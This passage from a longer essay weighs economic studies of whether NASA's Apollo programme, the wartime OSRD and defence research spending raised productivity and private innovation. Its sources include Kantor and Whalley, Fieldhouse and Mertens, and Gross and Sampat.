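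New staff are harder to find than new money, so a mission funded entirely with new money can still take its staff from other research. Gibbons said the collider would attract thousands of young scientists and engineers, most of whom would later take their skills elsewhere. That is a gain if they would otherwise have gone into fields such as law. But Weinberg agreed with Anderson that the glamour of particle physics was attracting graduate students who might have had more satisfying careers studying solids. Enrolment figures would help to show whether a mission brings people into science or takes them from other research, provided the figures cover neighbouring fields as well as the mission's own.

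### What difficulty adds

The last reply, from Stuhlinger, is that hard problems lead to ideas that targeted grants miss. Fermilab's magnets are a good example. A medical funder in the 1970s would have had little reason to pay for a thousand magnets, and without an order of that size nobody would have had to learn how to make the cable in bulk.

This defeats the third premise only if the difficulty of the goal is what produces the ideas. Missions also tend to have generous budgets, talented staff and years to work, all of which a funder could provide without a collider. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people over many years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes scientists published high-impact papers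 at a much higher rate. They had no mission, which suggests that targeted grants miss some ideas because the grants are short and their plans are fixed, as Anderson thought.

Nobody has run the equivalent comparison for missions, and it would be difficult because missions recruit people who were already good. The closest study would follow engineers who joined a programme and similar colleagues who stayed behind, and count how often other industries later used each group's inventions. It would still miss ideas like bulk cable-making, which spread through suppliers and belonged to no single engineer.

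## Did the Moon programme raise productivity?

Nobody has followed Apollo's engineers in this way, but economists have studied the places where they worked and the American economy as a whole, with different results. Kantor and Whalley compared counties and found that NASA's contractors grew without becoming more productive. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025), compared years and found that national productivity rose after Congress gave civilian agencies, including NASA, more money for research. Both studies are much better than the 1970s estimate by Chase Econometrics.

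### Comparing places

Between 1958 and 1992, output, employment and total factor productivity (TFP) grew faster in the industries that sold most to NASA than in other industries. But NASA was in a hurry, so it hired firms that were already good at what it needed, and in 1965 ten companies received nearly 70 per cent of its contract money. Firms such as Boeing and IBM might have grown faster than others even without the Moon programme.

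Kantor and Whalley therefore needed to know which places were suited to space work without relying on NASA's choices, so they used the Soviet Union's. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the CIA wrote regular estimates of Soviet space technology, which it has since declassified. Soviet engineers needed guidance and propulsion just as Americans did, but had no reason to care which technologies American companies were good at. Kantor and Whalley measured how closely the scientific terms in each American patent from before 1958 matched those in the CIA's reports, and used this to score each *county-industry*, meaning all the factories in one industry in one county, such as electronics in Los Angeles County. They treated those that scored above the median as having been suited to space work before NASA existed.

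They then made three comparisons at once: before and after 1958, high scores and low scores, and industries that sold heavily to NASA and industries that didn't. Two industries, electronics and transportation equipment (which includes aircraft), received almost 90 per cent of NASA's manufacturing contracts. Suppose that electronics grew by 60 per cent where scores were high and by 30 per cent where they were low. The difference is 30 points, but high scorers might have been growing faster in every line of business. If high-scoring furniture makers also outgrew low-scoring ones, by 10 points, only 20 points remain for the space race to explain. (These numbers are invented.)

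The 2023 draft of the study covered 86 urban counties and 19 industries in ten censuses of manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. Before 1958, space industries with high and low scores grew at about the same pace after accounting for the other industries, so the places with high scores don't seem to have been growing faster already.

After 1958 the high scorers got more of NASA's money and grew much faster. Kantor told the American Economic Association that their employment, capital and value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials) rose by about 35 to 50 per cent relative to places without the right technology. The two economists detected no gains in other industries in the same counties or in neighbouring counties.

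The contractors did not become more productive either. Their output grew roughly in step with their workforce and machinery. The estimated effect on productivity was close to zero, and it was no larger in the 1980s, when firms had had twenty years to find other uses for what they had learned.

Kantor's explanation is that Apollo "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. A 1972 survey of space scientists also concluded that NASA's contribution to most technologies was incremental. But the contractors kept inventing. High-scoring places produced nearly twice as many extra NASA patents after 1972 as during the race to the Moon, although the records for the earlier period are poor. So a lack of inventions probably doesn't fully explain why productivity stayed flat.

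### A multiplier that changed

Kantor and Whalley's published estimate of the fiscal multiplier is about 0.3, but older versions of the paper with different figures are still in circulation. The 2023 draft put the multiplier at about 1.6, close to the 1.8 that a survey of the research gives for local public spending in general, and reported a return of 77 per cent a year. In the abstract of the published version, they replaced "meaningful economic effects" with "only modest economic effects".

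In the draft, NASA's contracts looked like ordinary government purchases. After the revision they look worse, with a multiplier of 0.3 against the 0.6 to 0.8 that Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives as usual for general government spending. A multiplier of 0.3 is surprisingly low, because a dollar spent on a rocket part is already a dollar of some company's sales. Some of the money will have gone to suppliers elsewhere, but a figure this low also suggests that contractors took on NASA's work partly in place of other customers' orders.

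The productivity finding, which is the one that matters for a spinoff argument, did not depend on the multiplier and was the same in both versions.

### Comparing years

Fieldhouse and Mertens faced a different problem, which is that Congress may spend more on research when the economy is booming or because a promising technology has appeared. In either case, productivity might have risen without the extra money.

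They examined the research budgets of five agencies from 1947 to 2019: NASA, the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They found 257 cases in which an agency's research money rose by at least 5 per cent or fell by at least 2.5 per cent in a year, after inflation. For each one, they read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had acted. They set aside 46 changes that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had a long-term purpose, such as reducing deaths from cancer or putting a man on the Moon.

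They then tracked the economy for 15 years after each change, comparing TFP with what a forecaster would have expected from earlier data. The data included stock prices in high-technology industries, because investors often hear about promising inventions before the inventions affect output.

The results are for an increase in nondefence research funding that raises the government's *research capital* by 1 per cent. Research capital is the accumulated value of past research spending, less an allowance for knowledge going out of date, which official statistics put at about 16 per cent a year. Total factor productivity barely moved for the first few years. It was 0.16 per cent higher after ten years and 0.19 per cent higher after fifteen (margin of error 0.12 to 0.26).

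Other changes came in the order one would expect if research had raised productivity. Valuable patents increased before productivity did. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1 per cent higher after about ten years, which is roughly how long it takes to announce a programme, recruit students and train them. Because that figure combines all the sciences, it is also some evidence against the worry that missions only move scientists from one field to another. But it reflects all civilian research funding, so it doesn't show that a mission attracts more students than ordinary grants do.

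Companies also did slightly more research of their own, an effect known as crowding in. For each extra dollar of federal nondefence research capital, privately funded research capital rose by up to 20 cents.

Much of the extra nondefence money in these episodes went to NASA, so Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated the test with NASA's money alone and then without it. TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent in both cases, but the gain came later for NASA's money.

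### Defence research

Increases in defence research had no reliable long-run effect on productivity. Productivity showed some sign of a gain between two and eight years after the money was approved, but the gain later disappeared. By the end of the 15 years the estimate was negative, though generally too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Private research also rose, by up to 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital after about five years, and then fell below its starting level.

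Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that the kind of work, as well as secrecy, may explain the difference. *Basic research* seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind, *applied research* seeks it for a practical purpose, and *development* turns existing knowledge into products. Of each additional dollar of nondefence research spending, up to 32 cents went to basic research and up to 20 cents to applied research, while up to 66 cents of each additional defence dollar went to development. Arrow's view of basic research would predict such a difference.

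But this explanation fits NASA badly. NASA reached the Moon largely by paying companies to design and build things, so if development work produces few spillovers, its spending should have raised productivity about as little as the Pentagon's did. Instead, the estimated effect of NASA's spending was as large as that of the other civilian agencies. Either NASA's development work was unusually useful to other people, or the estimate for NASA is wrong, or the kind of research matters less than Fieldhouse and Mertens suppose.

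Fifteen years may also be too short to judge defence research. Even over that period, the estimates vary so much that Fieldhouse and Mertens decline to say whether the spillovers are positive or negative.

### How a return of 150 per cent arises

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that nondefence research returns 140 to 210 per cent a year, compared with about 7 per cent for ordinary capital. The calculation behind their estimate is short.

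Fieldhouse and Mertens first removed the effect of public building. Governments, mostly state and local ones, built more schools, universities and roads in the years after research budgets rose, adding as much as $1.46 of them for each extra dollar of nondefence research capital, and some of the productivity gain must have come from these. The researchers subtracted that part using other economists' estimates of what such building is worth. They then fitted one number to the whole 15-year path of productivity, rather than using only the end of it. They found that a nondefence increase that adds 1 per cent to all government research capital raises productivity by about 0.11 per cent. Nondefence research is about half of that capital, so adding 1 per cent to nondefence capital alone raises productivity by about 0.06 per cent, which economists call an *elasticity* of 0.06.

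For an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, the return works out as follows:

1. Nondefence research capital has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP since the Second World War, which here is $39 billion.
2. Adding 1 per cent to it costs $390 million.
3. Output rises by 0.06 per cent, or $600 million a year.
4. $600 million divided by $390 million is about 1.5, so the return is about 150 per cent a year.

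The same answer comes from dividing the elasticity by the capital stock as a share of GDP: 0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5.

The return is high because the stock of research capital is small, and a tiny improvement to a whole economy is worth a lot compared with $390 million. This also makes the result sensitive to small errors. If the true elasticity were 0.03 instead of 0.06, a difference that would be very hard to see by eye in national statistics, the return would be about 77 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate is 171 per cent, with a margin of error from 107 to 222. They assume that government offices and charities gain as much from research as businesses do. If they gain less, the return is lower.

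The 150 per cent is the return before depreciation. Research goes out of date, so keeping a dollar of research capital in place costs about 16 cents a year. Allowing for this, and discounting future gains at 7 per cent a year, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that, at their preferred rate of return, each dollar spent yields $7.43 in present value. The Congressional Budget Office's figure is similar, at $7.60. Both are within the range of $4 to $20 that Jones and Summers give for innovation in general.

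In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens checked whether their estimate of a 171 per cent return on nondefence research was compatible with earlier estimates. Jones and Summers had put the return on all American research at 67 per cent a year, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had put the return on private research at 55 per cent. For all three figures to hold, defence research must return just under 10 per cent. That is believable, but the calculation assumes that each kind of research kept the same share of the total for 75 years, when private research has grown enormously.

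### Whether both can be right

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Engineers working for NASA might write a program for testing structures that makes factories 1 per cent more productive, both in a county full of space contractors and in a county with none. The gain would appear in national figures but not in a comparison of the two counties.

Gains could also spread between industries. Kantor and Whalley used industries that sold little to NASA as a benchmark, so if better computers helped furniture makers and food companies everywhere, the benchmark rose too. They looked for gains in these industries near space contractors and found little, but that check would also miss a gain that reached the whole country.

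Their measure of productivity is based on revenue, so it could also have missed gains to customers. Suppose a plant learns to make twice as many components with the same workers and machines, and competition then halves the price. The plant's revenue and measured productivity stay the same, but its customers get twice as much for their money. Something similar happened with integrated circuits in the 1960s. National TFP adjusts for price changes, so it should include at least some of this benefit.

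Kantor and Whalley also left out universities, NASA's own research centres and everything outside manufacturing, which is why they describe their estimates as a lower bound. But universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the people working for NASA in 1965, and contractors for 90 per cent. If the contractors' work produced almost no spillovers, the remaining tenth of the workforce would have had to be extraordinarily productive to change the national figures. That is possible, since the universities and centres probably did much of the basic research, but it is unlikely. Any missing spillovers are more likely to have come from contractors outside manufacturing, because software and communications were among the things Apollo needed most.

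Two other results make a large national gain less likely. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied Department of Energy research grants to small firms and found that just under half of the spillovers were local. If NASA's spillovers were spread similarly, a large national effect should have come with a visible local one. In their draft, Kantor and Whalley also compared whole industries across the country, a comparison which would capture any gains that had spread between counties. After Sputnik, the industries that sold to NASA grew relative to others but did not become more productive relative to them. This test was weaker than the county comparison, because anything else that happened to those industries after 1957 could have affected the result.

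The national evidence has a different weakness. NASA's budget had only one very large rise and fall, growing from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966 and then shrinking. When Fieldhouse and Mertens dropped five years of data at a time, their result held up well unless they removed the late 1950s and early 1960s. Without those years, it was much less certain and, in a few cases, no longer statistically significant.

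The timing is also awkward for the NASA estimate. If gains from NASA's research take ten to fifteen years to appear, those from the big budget increases of the early 1960s would have arrived in the 1970s. But TFP growth averaged only 0.98 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, down from 1.98 per cent between 1947 and 1969. For the estimate to be right, growth in the 1970s would have had to be even lower without NASA's research, or the cuts that followed the Moon landing must have done real damage later. Either could be true. But those decades also saw two oil shocks and the end of a huge road-building programme, among other things, and a statistical model can allow for such events only roughly. Their effects would tend to average out if NASA's budget had risen and fallen dozens of times independently, but may not when there was only one rise and fall.

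The case for civilian research in general is stronger than the case for NASA alone, because the estimate is about the same size when NASA's money is excluded, though less precise. Kantor and Whalley have better evidence on Apollo itself, because they compare many places that had the same national history. The NASA-only test is weak support for a claim that the Moon programme greatly raised productivity. But Kantor and Whalley have not shown that it didn't, because they did not measure the gains Stuhlinger and Mazzucato had in mind, which reach people who have never dealt with a space contractor.

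Fieldhouse and Mertens's test also covers NASA spending in the decades after the landings, when the agency was paying for things like the International Space Station. Even if NASA's research did raise productivity, the Moon programme's share of that gain may be larger or smaller than its share of the spending.

### Following ideas instead of places

Patent citations avoid the problem with counties, because a patent lists earlier patents it builds on, wherever their inventors lived. In *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025) sorted American patents since the 1960s into space technology and the rest, and used citations between the two groups to measure how much ordinary technology depended on space technology. They used this measure in a model of the whole economy, in which new technology comes partly from ordinary research and partly from space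 inventions. They concluded that the aerospace sector had helped innovation and growth, particularly in the 1960s and 1970s.

This is evidence that ideas from space work spread, which Kantor and Whalley's county comparison can't rule out. It is weaker evidence of how much those ideas were worth, because a citation shows that two inventions are related but not that the later one would have failed to appear without the earlier. Linking citations to economic growth also depends on a model that assumes space inventions can raise productivity. The study would be useful support if the other results in this debate agreed, but it can't settle a disagreement between them.

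In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024), Arnaud Dyèvre of the London School of Economics matched patents to the accounts of firms listed on the stock market to see whether a firm did better when the government paid for research close to its own. Government research and productivity might rise together for other reasons, so he used two sources of chance variation. Changes in federal budgets affect some technologies more than others. Some patent examiners also approve applications more readily than others, and inventors don't choose their examiner.

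Dyèvre found that government-funded research produced spillovers two to three times as large as those from private research. Patents from public research cited more scientific papers and more often opened up new fields, and small firms used them disproportionately. He estimated that the decline in public research could explain about a third of the slowdown in American TFP growth since the Second World War. Fieldhouse and Mertens, using a very different method, reached a fairly similar estimate of a fifth to a quarter for the slowdown after the 1960s.

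Dyèvre's results provide little evidence about Apollo, however. He excluded the industries most exposed to federal spending, including aerospace and defence contractors, to avoid mistaking the effects of government orders for the effects of research. This removed the firms NASA paid most. Some of the remaining firms may have used NASA's ideas, but the study doesn't separate those ideas from ones that came from the NIH or the NSF.

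### NASA against other research

If NASA's money raised productivity by as much as Fieldhouse and Mertens's NASA-only test implies, a spinoff argument would pass most of the four-part test. In that case, the benefits came from the programme and would not have arrived within 15 years without it. National figures also reflect some of the losses, since fewer inventions by the radio manufacturers' engineers would have lowered TFP, but they leave out harms such as pollution.

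But the argument would still have trouble with the third part, which compares the programme with the best other use of the money. For a given increase in research capital, NASA's research had about the same effect as other civilian research but took longer. At the Green Book's discount rate, each five years of delay reduces the value of a gain by about a sixth. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute assumed that a dollar for NASA did as much good as a dollar for any other research. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates suggest that, if anything, this slightly overstated the benefit of spending on NASA.

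Patent data give a similar ranking. In 2025, Andrea Gazzani and colleagues studied company-owned patents from government-funded research and found the largest spillovers from work funded by the NIH and the NSF, followed by the Department of Energy and NASA.

The margins of error are wide enough that NASA could have been somewhat better than the others, or a good deal worse. The figures show no sign of the special productivity that people attribute to a hard goal. A member of Congress in 1961 who wanted only technological by-products, and could choose freely, would have had no reason to prefer the Moon programme to medical research.

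The conclusion changes if Stuhlinger was right that the money was never available for other research. If the alternative was a tax cut, a return anywhere near 150 per cent would have made Apollo a bargain even for people who didn't care about the Moon. On Kantor and Whalley's figures, the landing itself would have had to justify nearly all of the cost. The disagreement between the two studies therefore matters a great deal to anyone who accepts Stuhlinger's point, but much less to someone choosing between research programmes, because the by-products aren't a reason to choose the mission under either study's findings.

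### What data would settle it

The most useful new study would compare technologies instead of places or years. Researchers would use patents, as Kantor and Whalley did, to measure how close each American industry was to NASA's technologies before 1958, but they would ignore location. They would then test whether the closest industries became more productive than the others ten to fifteen years after NASA's budget rose. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are right about NASA, makers of medical instruments, for example, should have had larger productivity gains than shoemakers in every part of the country, whether or not they sold anything to NASA. If they didn't, the national estimate for NASA was probably a coincidence of timing.

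Part of the material already exists. Kantor and Whalley's *Data and Code* (2025), which anyone can download, covers manufacturing by county and industry from 1947 to 1992. Three things are missing:

- Figures for industries outside manufacturing, especially computing, communications and airlines.
- The amounts NASA spent at each university and at each of its own centres. These would show whether productivity rose around the places that did basic research, even though it didn't around the contractors.
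- Prices that allow for improvements in quality. Without them, a component that costs half as much and works twice as well can look like no progress at all.

Patent records from the 1960s also may not show NASA's role in some of the most commercially valuable inventions. NASA could let a contractor keep the rights to an invention, and patents did not yet have to state that the government had paid for the work. Contract files could help to identify these inventions.

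Even this study would miss a gain that reached every industry equally, since there would be no unaffected industry to compare with. The best hope of detecting such a gain is to compare countries. Several governments have started and cut large civilian space programmes at different times, and each rise and fall would be a separate test. But the benefits of research also cross borders, and Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that their estimates leave out whatever the rest of the world gained from American research.

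## What war and defence research did for civilian industry

Military research gives economists more changes in spending to study than the Moon programme, which had only one large rise and fall. They can draw on two world wars, the Cold War and the defence budgets of many countries. Any civilian benefit is also plainly a by-product, since governments ordered radar sets for defence rather than to help the television industry.

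### The wartime research office

In 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and several other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to let civilians organise research on weapons. Their committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). During the war it signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies, universities and other contractors, worth over $9 billion in recent prices. Before then the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. OSRD's contractors worked on radar, sonar, jet engines, malaria drugs and the mass production of penicillin. OSRD also started the research that became the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

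In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied how OSRD's wartime research affected American invention over the following decades. They used OSRD's archives and other records to identify 3,137 patented inventions that it had funded. They then divided the country's patents into *clusters*, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that had OSRD funding, and then compared high-share clusters with low-share ones from 1930 to 1970.

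The comparison would be misleading if OSRD had picked places that were about to grow anyway. It did favour strong laboratories, and nearly half its money went to MIT, Harvard and Caltech. But it chose projects for their use in the war and contractors for their speed. It put the main radar laboratory at MIT, although Boston was not a centre of the electronics industry, partly because a few scientists there knew about microwaves and the site was near an airport and the sea. The best support for the comparison is that, before the war, patenting had grown at about the same pace in clusters that later got a lot of OSRD work as in clusters that got less.

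Patenting in the funded clusters jumped during the war, fell when the contracts ended, and later rose sharply. Clusters with twice the OSRD share produced 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD work, after adjusting for their starting levels. In Middlesex County, home to MIT and Harvard, communications patents rose nearly thirty-fold during the war, then dropped to about their pre-war level, but by 1965 they had risen to more than ten times that level.

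The gains came entirely from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so OSRD sped up invention in places that were already inventive and did not create new centres. The gains also came mainly from electrical and electronic technology. Gross and Sampat still found an increase of about 40 per cent by 1970 when they looked at electrical and electronic clusters alone, which suggests that OSRD is not just getting credit for an electronics boom that would have happened anyway.

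Jobs and new firms show a similar pattern to patents. In 1980, electrical industries employed about 90 per cent more people in counties where OSRD had paid for related research than in counties where it had not. Doubling the OSRD share was also associated with 15 to 25 per cent more new firms in the 1940s and 1950s, and more than twice as many by the 1970s. These results are less secure than the patent results because Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment figures for comparison, and their records of new firms include only those that survived until 1980. The estimated effect on jobs has also changed between versions. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of an early draft, gives 60 to 65 per cent more jobs in communications and electronics in the 1970s for each doubling of OSRD patents, whereas the later figure is more than 100 per cent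 for a doubling of the OSRD share.

### Why the clusters kept growing

OSRD existed only for the war, so its contracts can't directly explain growth in the 1960s. Patents that cite OSRD patents explain none of the later growth, and the companies that had worked for OSRD explain little of it, so the growth doesn't seem to have come mainly from contractors developing their wartime inventions further. The government often kept paying for research in the same places during the Cold War, but that doesn't seem to explain the growth either, because the effect was about as large in clusters where the government funded few later patents as in clusters where it funded many.

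Gross and Sampat conclude that the clusters grew because of *agglomeration*, which the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall described. Firms in the same industry gain from being near one another because skilled workers can change employers without moving house, suppliers set up nearby and ideas spread. A burst of wartime research could bring together enough people and firms to start this process, which would then continue on its own.

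Patenting in the funded clusters fits this account. Patents increased from firms already there, local firms that had worked in other fields, distant firms in the same field and firms that had never patented before. The biggest patent-holder's share fell, and places where one firm had dominated patenting came to have many inventive firms. By the late 1960s the clusters' patents were about 15 per cent more likely than average to cite earlier work from the same cluster, although such citations were only about 2 per cent of the total.

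The case for agglomeration still rests partly on ruling out two alternatives, and neither has been fully ruled out. Patent citations can miss OSRD's influence, because a radar engineer who started a company in 1955 was using what OSRD had taught him whether or not his patents cited its patents, some of which the government had kept secret during the war. Gross and Sampat measured later government support by the patents it funded, which leaves out what the military bought. A large order can matter as much to a young industry as a research grant, as the Minuteman missile program's orders did for the integrated circuit.

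If they are right, a tally for OSRD like the one Pike made of sales from NASA inventions would miss most of the growth. Pike could include only products that someone had traced to NASA, and most of the growth from OSRD came from firms and patents with no direct link to it. But this kind of growth also owes less to the mission. If it came from bringing many engineers together in one place, a large civilian laboratory might have done just as well.

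### Growth or relocation

Comparing places can make relocation look like growth. Suppose two counties each produce 100 patents a year, and a firm that produces 10 of one county's patents moves to the other. The firm's new county now produces 110 patents to the old one's 90, which puts it 22 per cent ahead, although the country produces no more patents than before.

Some of this did happen after the war. Patenting declined in clusters with only a little OSRD work, and Gross and Sampat think that invention moving to the heavily funded clusters may have contributed to the widening gap. They say that their employment figures cannot separate new jobs from "share-stealing", meaning jobs gained at another county's expense. Population growth doesn't explain the gap, because patents per head rose as well, but relocation could still have contributed, since a firm can move its research without moving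 many people.

Comparing countries deals with part of the problem, since moves between American counties don't change the national total. Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France, technology by technology. In the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD funding, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970, though the two had not diverged in this way before the war. So the United States did become more inventive in these fields. But part of the gain may have come at the expense of other fields. In a parallel comparison of American and foreign inventors, the Americans seem to have lost a little ground in technologies with only light OSRD funding. The war had also damaged Britain and France, and if it set back their electronics industries more than their other industries, the comparison would overstate OSRD's effect.

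Even relocation can benefit the country if inventors do better work when they are close together, but patents can't show how much better. Kantor and Whalley found that space contractors went on inventing and hiring for decades without becoming more productive, and Gross and Sampat did not measure productivity. The wartime evidence is strong on where and what Americans invented, but much weaker on how much richer the research made them.

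### Company research that follows defence money

Researchers can also look for spillovers by measuring whether public research leads companies to spend more or less on their own research.

It is hard to tell which happens, because governments may give more money to industries that are already booming. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) avoids this problem by using changes in defence research budgets. It covers industries in many OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and individual firms in France. Aerospace normally gets a large share of a country's defence research money and textiles very little, so when a government raises that budget, one can predict that aerospace will get much more money and textiles hardly any more, regardless of how either industry is doing. The paper uses these predicted changes to estimate how private research responds.

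They found crowding in. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10 per cent, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 per cent. That is not the same as 50 to 60 cents for each public dollar. In an industry where companies spend $100 million on research and the government spends $10 million, an extra $1 million of public money would bring $5 million to $6 million of private money. Where the government also spends $100 million, a 10 per cent rise costs $10 million and brings the same $5 million to $6 million. (These budgets are invented.)

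A weakness of the method is that a government paying for more military research is often about to buy more aircraft as well. Companies may then do more research because they expect orders, not because they learned anything from the public research.

More private research benefits society only if the results are worth more than what the same people would otherwise have done. Some of it is competition for a contract, as when three aircraft makers each design a fighter and the air force buys one. Some of it moves engineers from medical equipment to missiles. The social return on private research is high on average, but nobody knows whether the research that companies do in response to defence money has as high a return.

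Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, which is better evidence of a social gain than the research spending itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens did not find a lasting productivity gain from American defence research, but the two results are compatible. A defence-heavy industry can improve relative to others partly by taking their best engineers, and a comparison between industries would then measure its gain against a baseline lowered by the others' losses.

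Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. Knowledge may have crossed borders, in which case foreign firms got it cheaply and estimates that count only one country's benefits are too low. Foreign firms may instead have spent more because their American or French rivals had become stronger. Companies would increase their research in either case, but only the spread of knowledge would clearly benefit the world.

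### When the money goes into pay

Statistics on research spending can also mislead because most of the money goes on salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that because the number of scientists can't grow quickly, extra government spending on research partly just raises their pay. In American wage data he found that federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closest to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about the research, also lists mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

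Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers who earn $100,000 each, or $10 billion in all. The government adds $1 billion, and pay rises by 5 per cent. The $11 billion now hires about 104,800 people, so 10 per cent more money has bought less than 5 per cent more research. A drug company that gets no public money also has to pay its chemists 5 per cent more. If it can't afford to, it drops some of its projects, and the public money has crowded out private research. If it does pay them more, the statistics show a 5 per cent rise in private research spending that could be mistaken for crowding in, even though the company is doing the same work as before.

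Society loses the work that the drug company drops. The pay rise only moves money from taxpayers and companies to the scientists.

Goolsbee's correction applies to anyone who measures research by what it costs, including Moretti and colleagues. They checked wages and employment, and their results suggest that firms did hire more research staff. The correction matters less for Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate of the return on civilian research, because they compared dollars spent with changes in productivity. Spending that only raises pay adds nothing to productivity, so their estimate already allows for it.

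The shortage should also ease with time. Higher pay attracts students, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found more new doctorates about ten years after civilian research budgets rose. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that American policy had put too much into increasing the demand for scientists without making sure universities would train more of them. This problem is especially severe for a mission with a ten-year deadline, because many of the people it encourages to study engineering will graduate too late to work on it.

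### A century of military spending

A long enough history should show crowding out at first and crowding in later. In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) found this pattern in quarterly American data they assembled for 1890 to 2015. To separate the effects of military spending from its causes, they used a record of when news broke about coming military spending, since wars seldom start because of the state of the American economy. They then estimated the effects on the economy over the next 15 years, using a model in which events up to 15 years earlier can affect each quarter.

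In the first few years after the news, patents, private investment and private consumption fell. From about the fifth year, investment and consumption were higher than they would otherwise have been, and patents and productivity rose in the medium to long run. Leaving out the Second World War did not change the main result.

The fiscal multiplier followed a similar path. It started at 1 or slightly more, dropped below 1 after the first year, and reached 1.7 to 2 after 15 years. Over 15 years, the multiplier includes gains from better technology as well as the effect of people spending their wages. At a multiplier of 1, the country breaks even, because it gets its warships and has as much of everything else as it would have had without them. Antolin-Diaz and Surico's average estimate for one version of the model is 1.77, which means each dollar of military spending leaves the country with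 77 cents more of everything else.

Taken at face value, this means that military spending has paid for itself even if the weapons were worth nothing. But the estimate is imprecise. One standard deviation either side gives a range of about 1.1 to 2.4, so a true value below 1 is unlikely but possible. The 125 years of data also contain only about eight separate 15-year periods, and the economy of 1900 had little in common with that of 2000.

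Antolin-Diaz and Surico think the long-run gains come from research, although research was only about 3 per cent of government spending over the period. Ten years after the military news, research spending was the only kind of government spending still clearly higher. To test this, they looked for unexpected jumps in public research spending, whatever the cause. These jumps clustered around the Manhattan Project, the years of Sputnik and Apollo, and President Reagan's missile-defence programme, and had little to do with the timing of wars in general. The Korean War, for example, brought a large military build-up but no large rise in defence research. Output grew more slowly at first after a jump in research than after military news, but the eventual gain was larger and lasted longer. Jumps in other public investment had shorter-lived effects, and jumps in day-to-day government spending had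 small ones.

The different kinds of spending have nearly always risen together, so their effects are hard to separate, and Antolin-Diaz and Surico call their evidence suggestive. Their measure of public research also includes civilian work such as NASA's, which is probably why they find lasting gains where Fieldhouse and Mertens, who looked at defence research separately, do not. If Antolin-Diaz and Surico are right about research, the best way to get the by-products of a military build-up is to fund the research without most of the other military spending.

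### Copying the wartime model

Gross and Sampat (2020) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD as a whole is a better model for a national effort on a new problem than the Manhattan Project, which advocates of such efforts often cite. They point out that the atomic bomb was only one of dozens of programmes that OSRD began. The patent results cover a large and varied collection of projects, some of which failed, such as the attempt to make synthetic penicillin. They are therefore poor evidence that one enormous project with a single goal would have similar effects.

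Gross and Sampat also warn against generalising from the war to other settings, though they think parts of the model are still useful in a crisis. They explain in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that research in a crisis has different aims. Speed matters more, and so does redundancy, which means paying several teams to attack the same problem in case most of them fail. That makes sense when a month's delay means thousands of deaths, but in peacetime it may just be an expensive way to get the same result slightly sooner.

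The war also made it easy to ignore crowding out. By the autumn of 1941, OSRD's research had already involved 78 per cent of the leading American physicists and 52 per cent of the leading chemists. Few people would have wanted them to work on civilian products during the war instead. Anyone judging a peacetime programme that took the same share of a country's physicists would have to count all the other work they gave up.

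OSRD mostly paid for applied research, and Gross and Sampat take its record as a sign that applied research can also have large returns. This is evidence against a common view of spillovers that favours basic research. Bush argued in his 1945 report to the president that the government should concentrate on basic research, and Arrow later expected markets to neglect it most. Gross and Sampat compare places that had more wartime research with places that had less. Their comparison can't show that war was a good way to get these returns, because no American county received the same money for civilian work in the early 1940s.

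## Why some programmes' results spread and others' did not

OSRD and Apollo both had urgent goals and worked mainly through outside contractors, yet the evidence of wider benefits is stronger for OSRD. So having a mission does not seem enough to determine how much others benefit from a programme.

A third position is that spillovers depend mostly on a programme's design: whether outsiders can use the results, what kind of research it pays for, and who chooses the problems. On this view, a Moon programme that shared all its findings might benefit the rest of the economy more than a medical programme that kept its findings secret.

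### Wartime secrecy orders

To build on an invention, people have to know about it and be allowed to use it. During the Second World War the US Patent Office could prevent both, because a law of July 1940 let it order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication might harm national defence. The applicant could not appeal the order and, while it lasted, could not disclose the invention or receive a patent.

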